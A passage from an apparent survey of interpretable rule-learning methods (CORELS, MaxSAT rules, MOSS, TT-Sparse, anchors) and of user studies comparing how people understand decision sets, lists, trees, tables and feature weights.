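share of training cases misclassified + λK,

where K is the number of rules, not counting the default. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it lowers the error by more than one percentage point. Every rule in an optimal list must then decide at least 1% of the training cases. An optimal list also cannot have more than 50 rules, because an empty list for two classes is wrong at most half the time and so scores at most 0.5.

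CORELS builds rule lists from the top down using a method called branch and bound. For each unfinished list, it adds the share of cases that the existing rules already misclassify to the penalty for those rules. Rules added further down can't undo these mistakes, so no completed version can score lower. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.30, and the first three rules of another list already misclassify 28% of the cases and carry a total penalty of 0.03. That list can't score below 0.31, so the algorithm discards it and every longer list that starts the same way. Among different orderings of the same rules, it keeps only the most accurate. On datasets with thousands of cases and hundreds of candidate rules, it usually found the best list in seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes.

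The proof applies only to this formula, the training data and the candidate rules. Because the penalty depends only on K, a rule with five conditions adds the same penalty as a rule with one. Only the step that produces the candidates can limit rule length.

Angelino and colleagues' leading example is a rule list that predicts whether someone will reoffend within two years. It predicts "yes" for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and "no" for everyone else. Since all three rules predict "yes", their order makes no difference, and the list is a decision set with "else" added. The argument that lists are hard to read because each rule depends on those above it therefore hardly applies. The researchers call such lists "completely interpretable" because the rules give a reason for each prediction, but they measured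 success by accuracy on held-out data.

### Rule sets from sampling and solvers

In 2017, Wang and co-authors published Bayesian rule sets, which apply the Bayesian approach to unordered rules. Antony and colleagues place this method among those that equate interpretability with having fewer conditions. It searches for a model by simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse model, though less often as the search proceeds.

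Like most of the methods so far, Bayesian rule sets choose from rules mined in advance. Dash, Günlük and Wei avoided this step in their 2018 paper on column generation. Their algorithm starts with a small pool of rules and repeatedly solves a subproblem to find a new rule that improves the model. Antony and colleagues object that the method becomes impractical on large datasets and works only with yes-or-no features and two classes.

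Malioutov and Meel use a MaxSAT solver instead. Such a program takes a collection of logical statements, each with a cost for violating it, and looks for the cheapest way to assign "true" and "false" to the variables. One group of variables records which conditions the model contains, and another records which training cases it is allowed to get wrong. Each condition costs 1 and each mistake costs λ, so the solver minimises

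number of conditions + λ × number of mistakes.

A larger λ produces longer and more accurate models, the opposite of its effect in CORELS. The user fixes the number of clauses in advance. By default, the model consists of "or" clauses joined by "and". For example, it could describe refused loan applicants as people whose savings are not high and who either do not have a high income or have a past default. Swapping the two classes and negating the result gives an ordinary rule set.

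The search can be slow, and training took an average of 2,000 seconds, apparently a time limit, on five of nine datasets. On one of these, Adult, the model was 75.5% accurate, while RIPPER reached 85.2% in half a second. Malioutov and Meel call the number of clauses or conditions an "effective proxy" for interpretability, and their experiments measure accuracy, model size and speed.

In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues also used logical solvers to build decision sets, partly because they found earlier guarantees against overlap too weak. Research in this line counts two rules as overlapping if any possible case could satisfy both, even if no training case does.

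Rules for different classes can avoid overlap in this sense only if they contain contradictory conditions. The loan policy with explicit refusals shows what that requires:

- If income is high and there is no past default, approve.
- If savings are high, approve.
- If savings are not high and income is not high, refuse.
- If savings are not high and there is a past default, refuse.

No applicant can satisfy both an approval rule and a refusal rule, and none is left to the default class. Every refused applicant also gets a reason. But the model has grown from two rules and three conditions to four rules and seven conditions.

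### Penalties on rules and penalties on conditions

CORELS counts rules and MLIC counts conditions, so they can rank two equally accurate models differently. Suppose the original loan set makes 40 mistakes on 1,000 past applications, and the bank considers two repairs, either of which would reduce the mistakes to ten. One adds a third rule, "if a guarantor signs, approve". The other adds two conditions to the savings rule, so that it also requires applicants to have held a job for two years and to be over 21. In both formulas, a lower score is better.

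| Model | Rules | Conditions | Error + 0.01 × rules | Conditions + 0.1 × mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 2 | 3 | 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| With the guarantor rule | 3 | 4 | 0.01 + 0.03 = **0.04** | 4 + 1 = **5** |
| With a longer savings rule | 2 | 5 | 0.01 + 0.02 = **0.03** | 5 + 1 = **6** |

Penalizing the number of rules selects the longer savings rule, while penalizing the number of conditions selects the guarantor rule. If the designer adds the two counts, as the 2016 objective does when its size and length terms have equal weights, both repairs score seven.

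On real data, too, a model with few rules can have long ones. Antony and colleagues tested DefragTrees, which simplifies a large collection of trees by merging regions so that fewer rules remain. Over 12 datasets it averaged six rules, fewer than any other method in the comparison, but its longest rule had ten conditions on average. Its model for a dataset of spam emails had seven rules and would rank among the more interpretable by rule count alone, but at least one of those rules had 23 conditions.

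### Several values in one condition

Counting conditions is also problematic because the count depends on what the rule language allows. Wang (2017), in *Multi-Value Rule Sets*, gives the example of a rule for people who are married or divorced and live in California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon. Covering this group takes eight rules with 16 conditions in total if each condition can include only one value, but one rule with two conditions if a condition can include several. A single condition can also cover several numeric ranges, such as age below 30 or between 40 and 50.

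Wang's model accounts for these longer conditions in its prior, which uses Poisson distributions for the number of rules and for the number of values in each rule. The rule about the four states therefore has a length of six. Another part of the prior favours reusing features that a rule already contains. For example, it favours "California or Texas, and married" over "California, married, and at least 45 years old" because the first involves two features and the second involves three, although both have three values.

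The search is a form of simulated annealing that builds rules as it goes, without mining them first. As it finds better models, it can raise the minimum number of cases a rule must cover to be worth including, which shrinks the remaining search space. Wang counts a model as more interpretable when it has fewer rules, shorter rules and fewer features. In Wang's usability study, participants found multi-value rule sets easier to use than rival rule models.

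### Stable rules and high coverage

A model can be short and still change completely when its owner retrains it. Liu and Mazumder (2025), in *MOSS*, therefore add stability to sparsity and accuracy as a requirement for interpretable rules. To measure it, they train the same algorithm on different portions of a dataset and compare every pair of resulting models:

stability = 2 × number of shared rules / total number of rules in both models.

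Two models of 15 rules with five rules in common score 10/30, or one third. MOSS starts with about 1,000 candidate rules from a random forest and counts how often each appears across the trees. It then looks for the most accurate combination of at most *k* rules (15 in the main experiments) whose combined frequency reaches a chosen minimum. By varying that minimum, the user can see how much accuracy the model loses for each gain in stability.

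Liu and Mazumder illustrate the trade-off between stability and accuracy with five splits of one dataset. SIRUS, which selects rules for stability alone, produced five models that shared two rules and explained 74% of the variation in the outcome on average. RuleFit, which selects for accuracy alone, explained 85%, but its five models had no rule in common. The five MOSS models shared four rules and explained 83%, so on this dataset at least, most of the instability could be avoided with little loss of accuracy.

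Liu and Mazumder argue that people are unlikely to trust an algorithm whose rules change greatly after small changes in the data. The claim is plausible, but their experiments measure only the models. MOSS predicts by adding up weighted rules, so a reader simulating it has to do arithmetic as well as check conditions.

Antony and colleagues found that the 2016 method left most test cases uncovered, and they made coverage the goal of their own method, CDPR. It first discards candidate rules that are too inaccurate or too long. Its main version then selects the rule that covers the most cases, removes every candidate that shares too many of its cases with that rule, and repeats until it reaches the maximum number of rules. The user sets these limits directly. A limit of eight rules with at most four conditions each is easier to understand than a weight of 200 on a length term.

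On the same 12 datasets, this version covered an average of 97% of test cases, compared with 35% for the 2016 decision sets, and was right 85% of the time, compared with 82%. The models were about the same size, with seven rules compared with eight and no rule longer than four conditions, so the improvement in coverage did not come from adding rules.

Coverage is an imperfect measure of explanation. The tuning allowed rules with accuracy as low as 60%, and such a rule can cover many people without explaining much. A set that describes only one class will also have low coverage by design. The loan set, for example, covers nobody who is refused, even though its default has a clear meaning for those people. Antony and colleagues assess interpretability by coverage, the number of rules and the length of the longest rule, and do not test whether people understand the models better.

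### Rules from a neural network

In *TT-SPARSE*, Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) learn rules by training a neural network. Each unit selects a few yes-or-no features, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. Because a unit has only a few inputs, the researchers can list its output for every combination of inputs in a truth table, then simplify the table into rules.

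A single unit can represent the loan policy if high savings has a weight of 2, high income a weight of 1 and a past default a weight of −1, with a constant of −0.5. The total is above zero for five of the eight possible combinations: all four with high savings, and the one with high income, no past default and savings that are not high. A standard simplification algorithm reduces these five combinations to the two approval rules.

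The difficulty in training is choosing which features each unit uses, because neural networks learn through many small adjustments but a feature is either selected or not. TT-Sparse uses a strict selection to make predictions and a gradual version of it to calculate how to adjust the weights.

The extracted rules, which Soegeng and colleagues describe as exact, match the trained network for feature combinations that occur in the training data. For other combinations, the simplification step may assign whichever answer makes the rules shorter. With six features per unit, this reduces the average number of conditions from 19 to seven. The rules may therefore disagree with the network on a new case with one of these combinations, and nothing in the training data supports their answer. The final prediction is a weighted sum of the rules and the original features, so the rules alone do not determine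 it.

Across 28 datasets, TT-Sparse predicted better than most other rule learners, often with fewer conditions. All three researchers are affiliated with a company that sells applications of the method. They measured complexity as the total number of conditions plus the constant term, and they report no test on readers.

### Where the size limits come from

Many of these papers refer to limits on what people can handle, but they apply the limits to different things. Letham and colleagues cite psychological research from 1956 for the claim that people can handle only a handful of "cognitive entities" at once. Wang applies a limit of seven plus or minus two to features. Liu and Mazumder consider up to 15 or 20 rules manageable. A model with 18 rules and 12 features would be within Liu and Mazumder's limit but exceed Wang's.

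Soegeng and colleagues say rule sets become "functionally unintelligible" above a threshold of 50, for which they cite Lage and colleagues' experiments. By that standard, the versions of their own models in their main results would be unintelligible on 20 of the 28 datasets. On one dataset of board-game positions, the average is 262.

Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles*, are more cautious about what such counts mean. Their rules can contain weighted sums, such as "income minus three times debt is at least 10,000". They measure complexity by adding the number of rules, the number of conditions and the number of variables in those conditions. A rule with only this weighted condition scores four, and a rule with only the condition "income is at least 10,000" scores three, although the first requires multiplication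 and subtraction. They acknowledge that their measure mainly reflects the memory needed to store a model and does not capture the added difficulty of mental arithmetic. They suggest weighting the three counts differently but do not specify the weights.

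## Do people understand decision sets better than lists, trees, tables or feature weights?

Lakkaraju and colleagues were among the few designers of rule models to test their model on people. Their 2016 user study is the main evidence that people understand decision sets better than decision lists, although later papers have cited it for claims it didn't test.

### Sets and lists in the 2016 study

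The researchers recruited 47 students from a Stanford data mining course. The students already knew how "and", "or" and "if-then-else" work, so they were not lay participants. Each student saw one model learned from the medical records, either a decision set or a Bayesian decision list, and answered twelve questions about it online.

Ten questions were true or false. Each listed a few facts about an imaginary patient and asked whether they were enough to be absolutely sure of a diagnosis. For example, if the facts are that a patient smokes and has a respiratory illness, but the lung cancer rule also requires an age of at least 50, the answer is no. The other two questions asked the student to use the rules to describe, in plain language, all the characteristics of patients with a given disease.

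Two evaluators marked the descriptions independently. A correct description had to explain every rule for the disease and follow the model's logical structure. The evaluators agreed on 84 of the 94 descriptions (89.36%), and the researchers dropped the other ten.

| Measure (standard error in brackets) | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| True/false questions, share correct | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.82 (0.02) |
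| True/false questions, seconds each | 28.2 (1.5) | 36.3 (3.8) |
| Descriptions, share correct | 0.81 (0.06) | 0.17 (0.06) |
| Correct descriptions, seconds each | 113.4 (8.3) | 396.9 (47.9) |
| Correct descriptions, words each | 31.1 (1.1) | 120.6 (16.8) |

Both differences in accuracy are more than six times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The time difference on the true/false questions is less certain because it is only about twice its standard error. The paper's introduction says students were three times more accurate when they wrote descriptions from a set, but the figures in its results table show they were nearly five times more accurate.

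The students' mistakes suggest why the lists were harder. With either form, some students explained only one rule when a disease had several. Readers of sets also sometimes left out a condition. Readers of lists forgot that a rule applies only when the rules above it fail, or described one disease in terms of another, such as by saying that depression is likely "if a patient has not been diagnosed with lung cancer". Lakkaraju and colleagues found that most students described both forms as separate groups of conditions with nothing connecting them, which is correct only for sets.

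### How much of the difference comes from "else"?

Correctly describing a class from the paper's printed decision list can take many conditions. Three of the list's rules predict depression. The researchers count each rule as including the conditions of every rule above it, which gives these three rules 4, 8 and 10 conditions, or 22 in total. The printed decision set has two rules for depression, with five conditions in total. A careful writer could shorten the list's 22 conditions by removing repetition, but would still have to exclude the patients to whom the lung cancer and diabetes rules apply first.

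The students did worse with the list even though it was probably the shorter text, which is good evidence that its "else" structure caused errors. The medical set has about 38 conditions in its 12 rules. The list has 11 rules with a reported average length of 8.46, but that figure includes the conditions of all earlier rules. If the 11 rules were equally long, each would have about 1.4 conditions of its own, or about 16 in the whole list.

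But the two models also differed in content. The set averaged two rules per disease. The list left out the two rare blood cancers and averaged almost three rules for each of the other four diseases. A student describing a disease from the list therefore probably had more rules to explain, regardless of how the rules were connected.

The marking may also have favoured the sets. Some patients satisfy rules for two diseases, so a complete description of the patients the set assigns to lung cancer would have to exclude those the tie-breaking function assigns to another disease. For the default disease, it would have to include every patient who satisfies no rule. The marking guidelines in the paper mention neither ties nor the default class, so it seems that a reader of a set could get full marks for restating the rules, while a reader of a list had to work out which patients each rule actually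 applied to.

The times and word counts for descriptions are the weakest part of the comparison, because the researchers averaged them over correct descriptions only. If the two groups were about equal in size, only seven or eight descriptions based on the list were correct. The students who wrote them were probably the most careful in the group, and they had to write out the exclusions. Students who ignored "else" may have finished quickly, but their times are not in the averages. Correct descriptions took 3.6 seconds per word with the set and 3.3 with the list, so the extra time with the list corresponds almost entirely to the extra words.

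The study also didn't ask participants to work out the model's prediction from all the facts about a patient. Lists have an advantage on that task because the first rule that holds determines the prediction, so no ties can occur. The 2016 results support sets for people who need to describe a class or judge whether partial information is sufficient, but they don't show that sets are easier to simulate.

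### Predicting single cases with five rule models

Wang asked for predictions of single cases in an online quiz. She gave it, for course credit, to 70 undergraduates who had spent a few weeks in a machine learning class, and 66 of them passed a screening question about rules. The models predicted whether credit card holders would default on a payment, using a dataset Wang chose because it produced the smallest models.

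Each student used one model from each of five methods. After instructions and an example, the student made predictions for two cases, and Wang recorded the answers and the total time spent understanding and using the model. One method, scalable Bayesian rule lists, produces lists similar to those in the 2016 study. The sizes below are averages over the five versions of each model.

| Model | Conditions | Features | Students' accuracy | Time |
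|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-value rule sets | 10 | 5 | Highest, with Bayesian rule sets | Shortest |
| Bayesian rule sets | 17 | 8 | Highest, with multi-value rule sets | Slightly longer |
| Scalable Bayesian rule lists | 15 | 10 | Lowest | Third shortest |
| RIPPER | 23 | 12 | In between | More than twice the shortest |
| CBA | 35 | 6 | In between | More than twice the shortest |

Students generally took longer to use larger models. They were faster with models from the three methods that favour small models than with those from RIPPER and CBA, which had the most conditions. But they made the most mistakes with the Bayesian lists, even though these had fewer conditions than three of the other models. Wang suggests that "else if" made the lists harder to understand than the unordered rules of the other four methods.

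That explanation fits the mistakes in the 2016 study, but Wang's classification of the models is open to question. She counts CBA as unordered, whereas Lakkaraju and colleagues treat it as a list. If the students also saw CBA's rules as a list, order alone cannot explain why the Bayesian lists came last. The Bayesian lists also used twice as many features as the multi-value sets. Each student made only two predictions per model, so one mistake reduced their score from 100% to 50%.

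### Trees, tables and text

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) cites the 2016 study for the claim that short, separate rules are easier to interpret than lists or trees, but the students in that study did not see any trees.

Other experiments have compared trees with tables and with text. A decision table gives each feature its own column and each combination of conditions its own row. The loan policy looks like this, with a dash where a feature makes no difference:

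| Savings high? | Income high? | Past default? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | Approve |
| No | Yes | No | Approve |
| No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| No | No | – | Refuse |

Exactly one row matches each applicant, so the table needs no default class or tie-breaking. But it has nine filled condition cells, compared with three conditions in the original decision set.

*Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) reviews three comparisons of formats for presenting rules, and a different format did best in each. Subramanian and colleagues asked people to simulate investment strategies, and trees worked better than tables. In another experiment, structured if-then-else text worked better than trees or tables when people had to find the conditions that lead to a given action. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared tables, trees and rule lists on several tasks, with models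 of different sizes, and tables did best.

Differences between tasks may explain some of the disagreement, because the format that works best for one task may not work best for another. A reader using a tree to decide on one applicant follows a single path from the root. To find everyone the bank refuses, the reader has to locate every "refuse" leaf and trace each path back. In a table, the reader scans columns for both tasks, starting from the decision column for the second.

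These formats also differ in layout. A tree is usually a diagram, a table is a grid, and a list is lines of text. An experiment that compares them tests logical form and layout together, unless the experimenter separates the two.

### One decision set in four layouts

Yuan and colleagues kept the rules the same and changed only their appearance, in an experiment that they also describe in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021). They recruited 338 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Every participant saw the same 18 rules, which used eight features and had at most three conditions each, in one of four layouts:

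- ordinary lines of text;
- text in a grid, with a column for each feature;
- the same grid, with small coloured cells in place of the words "low", "medium" and "high";
- the same grid, with both words and coloured cells.

An algorithm had learned the rules from diabetes records. In a pilot study, participants guessed the answers from what they knew about diabetes and hardly looked at the rules. So the researchers replaced feature names such as "age" with the names of minerals, and the model now appeared to predict the risk of an invented disease.

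Participants watched a four-minute video, passed a quiz and practised on another set of rules. They then answered two kinds of multiple-choice questions. "Estimation" questions gave features and asked about predictions, such as the most common prediction among rules with a condition that matches a high calcium level. "Characterisation" questions gave a prediction and asked about features, such as the most common magnesium value among the rules that predict high risk. After removing people who answered implausibly fast or very slowly, the researchers had 73 to 78 participants per layout.

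| Change from ordinary text | Text in a grid | Cells in a grid | Words and cells in a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation, seconds | −18.4 | −19.4 | −18.6 |
| Estimation, accuracy | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Characterisation, seconds | −7.4 | −11.5 | −9.9 |
| Characterisation, accuracy | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

With ordinary text, people took about 40 seconds to answer an estimation or characterisation question. Putting the features in columns cut the time by almost half for estimation and by about a fifth for characterisation. Colouring the cells saved a few more seconds on characterisation but made little difference to estimation. Accuracy hardly differed between layouts, as the researchers had predicted. On estimation questions, people were slightly more confident with the grids, although the researchers had expected them to be most confident with familiar text.

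Because the rules were identical, the layout must have caused the differences in time. Excluding slow participants probably made the estimated effect smaller, since ordinary text was the slowest layout. The effect is large compared with the eight-second difference between sets and lists on the 2016 true/false questions. It may also be one reason tables did best in the 2011 study, since a table also aligns its features in columns.

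However, the questions mainly tested searching. A rule that mentions high calcium may contain two other conditions that the person does not meet, so counting such rules does not give the model's prediction for that person. Columns make it easy to find every rule that mentions calcium, but they may help less when a reader has to check all the conditions of one rule, because those conditions are further apart.

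### Rules that explain another model

Rules can also explain a model that is too complex to read, such as a neural network. The reader then tries to predict what the model will do, and the rules are useful only to the extent that they match its predictions.

Ribeiro and colleagues developed anchors for this purpose. An anchor is a rule that explains one prediction by giving conditions that are nearly sufficient for it. Suppose a model classifies the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive. The method keeps "not" and "bad", replaces other words at random, and checks how often the prediction stays the same. If it stays the same at least 95% of the time, those two words are an anchor. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time until the rule meets that threshold with high confidence. Short anchors are preferable because they tend to apply to more cases.

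The main alternative was LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers, which gives each feature a weight that reflects its influence near one case. In the example, "not" receives a positive weight. A reader might expect "not" to count in favour of a positive prediction elsewhere, but in "not good" it has the opposite effect. Ribeiro and colleagues call this "unclear coverage" because the weights do not show where they stop applying. An anchor, by contrast, applies only when all its conditions hold.

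In their user study, people predicted a model's behaviour on new cases with higher precision and less effort when they had anchors than when they had linear explanations or none. Precision means the share of correct answers among the cases where people felt confident. Someone who makes ten confident predictions in 100 cases and gets nine right has a precision of 90%, while someone who makes 80 and gets 64 right has a precision of 80%, though she can predict the model in far more cases. The measure suits situations where false confidence is dangerous. But it favours a format that makes clear when to give no answer, and people can reach high precision without understanding most of the model. The researchers acknowledge that their anchors explain only part of a model's behaviour.

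*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) uses two-level decision sets to explain a whole model. The outer conditions define a group, such as people who smoke and do not exercise, and the inner rules describe how the model makes predictions within that group. A doctor who wants to know how the model makes predictions for smokers can choose smoking as a feature for the outer level, and the algorithm then defines the groups using only the chosen features.

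The algorithm rewards agreement with the complex model, wide coverage, little overlap and few conditions. It also discourages using the same feature in both a group's definition and its inner rules, which keeps the two separate. The user caps the number of rules, the number of groups, and the number of conditions in any group definition or inner rule.

In user studies, participants used either these explanations or those from rival methods to answer questions about a complex model's behaviour. The researchers conclude that their explanations let people reason about the model accurately and quickly. Because each method produced its own explanation, the comparison can show which complete method worked better, but it cannot separate the effect of two levels from that of different content. People can also understand an explanation perfectly and still mispredict the model where the two disagree.

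### Rules and feature weights in 2026

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of rules with weights. It reports that earlier results were mixed. According to the paper, anchors helped in some prediction tasks, but a broader study found that LIME helped people predict a model better than rules did.

The rules formed a decision tree, and the weights came from a linear model. To use the weights, a reader multiplies each feature's value by its weight, adds the results, and checks whether the total is above zero. Both the tree and the weights explained a small neural network that used six features to predict either the quality of a wine or whether a mushroom was edible.

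The researchers first watched 24 undergraduates use the explanations while thinking aloud. With the tree, students compared one feature with its threshold, followed the branch and repeated this. With the weights, some did approximate sums, while others avoided arithmetic and only noted which features were high or low and which way each pushed the prediction. One student remembered the first weight but forgot the rest, and another recalled the right feature in the tree but the wrong threshold.

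The main experiment had 340 Prolific participants. Another 300 people failed a comprehension test and were excluded, so the results describe only the roughly half of lay people who passed. Each participant saw trees, weights or a random mixture of both. The trees had two or three levels, and the weights covered three or six features, but these differences in complexity had no significant effect.

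Participants predicted the network's answer in 40 trials, some with the explanation on the screen and some from memory, and learned the correct answer after each one. In another 40 trials they had to change one feature to alter the network's prediction. The researchers chose the cases so that both explanations agreed with the network 90% of the time.

| Share of correct predictions | Explanation visible | From memory |
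|---|---|---|
| Tree, mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Tree, wine | 74.8% | 63.9% |
| Weights, mushrooms | 65.6% | No significant difference |
| Weights, wine | No significant difference | 72.3% |

Following the tree without mistakes would have given a score of about 90%, and guessing would have given 50%. Participants who could see the tree scored between the two, although it never had more than three levels. Hiding the tree lowered scores by 11 to 15 percentage points, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. Remembering that alcohol counts in favour of one class is useful even without the exact weight, but a reader who forgets a threshold in the tree may take the wrong branch.

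Which explanation worked better depended on the data. For mushrooms, the tree beat the weights by 13 points when participants could see the explanation. For wine, the weights beat the tree by eight points when participants worked from memory. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the tree succeeded with mushrooms because the features in that dataset have effects that are less linear, which suits a tree, and because the mushroom tree was slightly smaller than the wine tree. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the tree's content from the effect of its size.

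Changing the prediction was harder. For wine, participants succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with trees. For mushrooms, the difference was not significant. The wine participants may have used the tree's rules correctly and failed because the rules only approximated the network. For example, if the tree has an alcohol threshold of 11, raising a wine's alcohol from 10.9 to 11.1 changes the tree's prediction, but the network's boundary may be elsewhere. Participants with trees made smaller changes than those with weights, probably because they aimed just past a remembered threshold.

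The researchers also built a computer model of how people reason with each explanation. After they fitted it to each participant's answers, its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with participants' average accuracy across 12 experimental conditions. They used the model to estimate that people who had seen trees repeated an earlier change in about 43% of the trials where the task was to change a prediction. This strategy is quick but often fails. The researchers did not directly observe people using it.

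### Separating form, size and layout

A difference in how well people understand two models can be attributed to the models' logical form only if other explanations are unlikely. The comparisons reported in enough detail to judge this vary greatly in what they held constant.

| Study | Comparison | Same decisions? | Same size? | Same layout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | Set and list | No | Similar rule count, probably fewer conditions in the list | Yes |
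| Wang | Five rule models | No | No | Probably |
| Yuan and colleagues | One set in four layouts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | Tree and weights | No, but equal agreement with the network | No common measure | No |

The effect of layout is the best established, at least for searching through rules. Wang's students most likely needed so much longer with CBA and RIPPER because of the models' size, although the models also differed in content. The students who failed to describe lists correctly in 2016 most likely did so because of the lists' form, since their mistakes involved the "else" structure and the list was probably shorter than the set. None of these experiments shows that sets are easier than trees. The choice between rules and weights seems to depend on the data and on whether people can look at the explanation while they use it.

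Comparing a set with a list while holding both content and size constant is difficult, because rewriting a learned list as a set means spelling out the exclusions, which makes the set much longer. An exception is a model whose rules for different classes can never overlap, such as the version of the loan policy with two approval rules and two refusal rules. It makes the same decisions with or without "else" between the rules. Researchers could test whether people are confused by the word itself or by the exclusions it usually implies by showing this model to one group with "else" and to another without it.

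## Which kinds of complexity slow lay readers down?

A designer who wants a more readable decision set can cut the number of rules, shorten them or make them overlap less. Comparisons between whole models don't show which of these changes helps most, so researchers at Harvard and Google used only decision sets and changed one kind of complexity at a time. They recruited lay participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Narayanan and colleagues published the first experiments in 2018. Lage and colleagues, the same team with one new member, published a larger second round in 2019.

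### Meals and medicines for aliens

Both rounds used the same two fictional settings. In the recipe domain, participants read that a machine learning system had studied a group of aliens and learned what each one likes to eat in situations such as weekends or snowy weather. In the clinical domain, the system had learned which medicines suit each alien's symptoms. Participants had no prior beliefs about alien diets, so they had to rely on the rules. Each question concerned a different alien, which discouraged participants from carrying conclusions over between questions.

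The food and medicine domains were meant to feel very different, because a wrong meal is only unpleasant while a wrong medicine could kill. The rules in both had the same logical structure and differed only in their words. To make the medicines as easy to recognise as the foods, the researchers gave each one the same first letter as its class, so antibiotics had names such as Aerove and Adenon.

The rules are more complicated than those in most learned models because a line can contain "or" as well as "and", and its output is a combination of categories instead of a single class. One line in Lage and colleagues' technical report is "calm or nodding and sunny → spices or vegetables and grains". This means that an alien who is calm, or who is nodding on a sunny day, wants either spices or a meal with both vegetables and grains.

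Some lines recommend nothing and only define a concept for other lines to use. The researchers call such a concept a cognitive chunk. An example in the 2018 paper defines "windy" as checking the news or coughing. The following question uses that chunk, and the other details are invented:

- Checking the news or coughing → windy.
- Snowing or humid → vegetables.
- Weekend and windy → fruit and grains.

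In one example, the alien is coughing on a weekend, and the system recommends an apple and a bagel. The task is to decide whether the alien will be satisfied. The first line defines coughing as "windy". Being windy on a weekend meets the condition in the third line, which calls for fruit and grains. A dictionary on the screen lists apples as fruit and bagels as grains, so the alien will be satisfied.

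This is a verification question, the only kind in the 2018 experiments. Lage and colleagues added two others. In a simulation question, participants have to work out a suitable recommendation themselves, in this case fruit and grains. In a counterfactual question, they see the recommendation and a change to one of the facts, and have to say whether the alien's satisfaction would change. If "coughing" became "snowing", for example, "windy" would no longer hold and the second line would apply instead of the third. The alien would then want vegetables, so its satisfaction would change.

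A chunk can also remain unnamed. In the example, this would mean deleting the first line and changing the third to "weekend and either checking the news or coughing → fruit and grains". The decisions stay the same, but the set has one fewer line and one of the remaining lines is longer.

### The 2018 experiments

Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people, 100 for each of six experiments, and analysed 452 of them. They excluded nearly all the others for failing practice questions. In each domain, one experiment varied the size of the decision set, another varied the chunks, and a third varied repetition, meaning how often the alien's observed features appeared in the rules. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. They analysed response times only for correct answers, and subtracted each person's average time to adjust for differences between fast and slow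 readers.

Neither extra lines nor extra chunks clearly slowed readers down more. Each extra line added 3.8 seconds in the recipe domain and 3.3 in the clinical domain, while each extra chunk added 8.4 and 4.6. But the sets varied more in lines (two to ten) than in chunks (one to five). Over those ranges, lines added about 30 seconds in the recipe domain and 26 in the clinical domain, and chunks added about 34 and 18.

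People were 15 seconds faster in the recipe domain and 12 seconds faster in the clinical domain when the chunks (combinations of conditions) had no names. The researchers had expected names to help, because a name saves the reader from processing a long combination each time it appears.

In the clinical domain, two effects on accuracy were also significant: people made more mistakes with longer sets and fewer with more chunks. The paper presents the effect sizes as logistic regression weights, but they are too small to fit the reported p-values, so they are probably changes in the share of correct answers. If they are, accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points between two lines and ten, and rose by about 17 points between one chunk and five. Narayanan and colleagues wonder whether new concepts force people to concentrate, in which case longer response times could sometimes reflect more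 careful reading.

### The 2019 experiments

For the second round, Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people, 150 for each of six experiments, and paid them $3 for about 20 minutes of work. The analysis included only 367 of them. Participants had to answer all three practice questions in one of two sets correctly to be included, so the results come from people who could already handle logical rules. Most lived in the United States or Canada, and more than half had a university degree.

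The size experiments used sets of two, five or ten lines, with two or five terms in each recommendation ("output terms"). The chunk experiments used one, three or five chunks, named or unnamed. In the repetition experiments, each observed feature appeared between two and five times. The table shows the change in seconds, calculated by multiplying the estimated effect of each step by the number of steps. "n.s." means not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

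| Change | 2018, clinical | 2018, recipe | 2019, clinical | 2019, recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten lines instead of two | +26 | +30 | +9 | +8 (n.s.) |
| Five output terms instead of two | +5 (n.s.) | +4 (n.s.) | +7 | +5 (n.s.) |
| Five chunks instead of one | +18 | +34 | +24 | +24 |
| Unnamed chunks instead of named | −12 | −15 | −13 | −8 |
| Five appearances of a feature instead of two | +6 (n.s.) | +7 | +6 (n.s.) | +3 (n.s.) |

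In the 2019 paper, chunks added about as much time as in the 2018 paper, but lines added only about a third as much. This is why it ranks chunks first, size second and repetition last, whereas the 2018 paper described extra lines as having the largest effect.

The correction is needed because, among many tests, some will look significant by chance. The 2019 results contain 66 tests, so a p-value must be below 0.05/66, or about 0.00076, to count as significant. By that standard, the effects of lines and output terms on time were significant only in the clinical domain, but the paper's text reports them as significant only in the recipe domain. Three other statements in the text about differences between the domains also reverse the pattern in the printed p-values, so someone probably swapped the labels in either the text or the table. The mistake makes little difference to the size of the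 effects, since the estimates for the two domains are similar.

None of the kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy first, so people took longer on hard questions instead of getting them wrong. They had also used the practice questions to exclude many of the people most likely to make mistakes.

The kind of question did affect accuracy. In the size experiments, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high for counterfactual questions as for simulation questions. Counterfactual questions also took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and verification questions took 4 to 16 seconds longer. The researchers suggest that on both kinds of question, people first worked out the system's prediction and then did the rest of the task.

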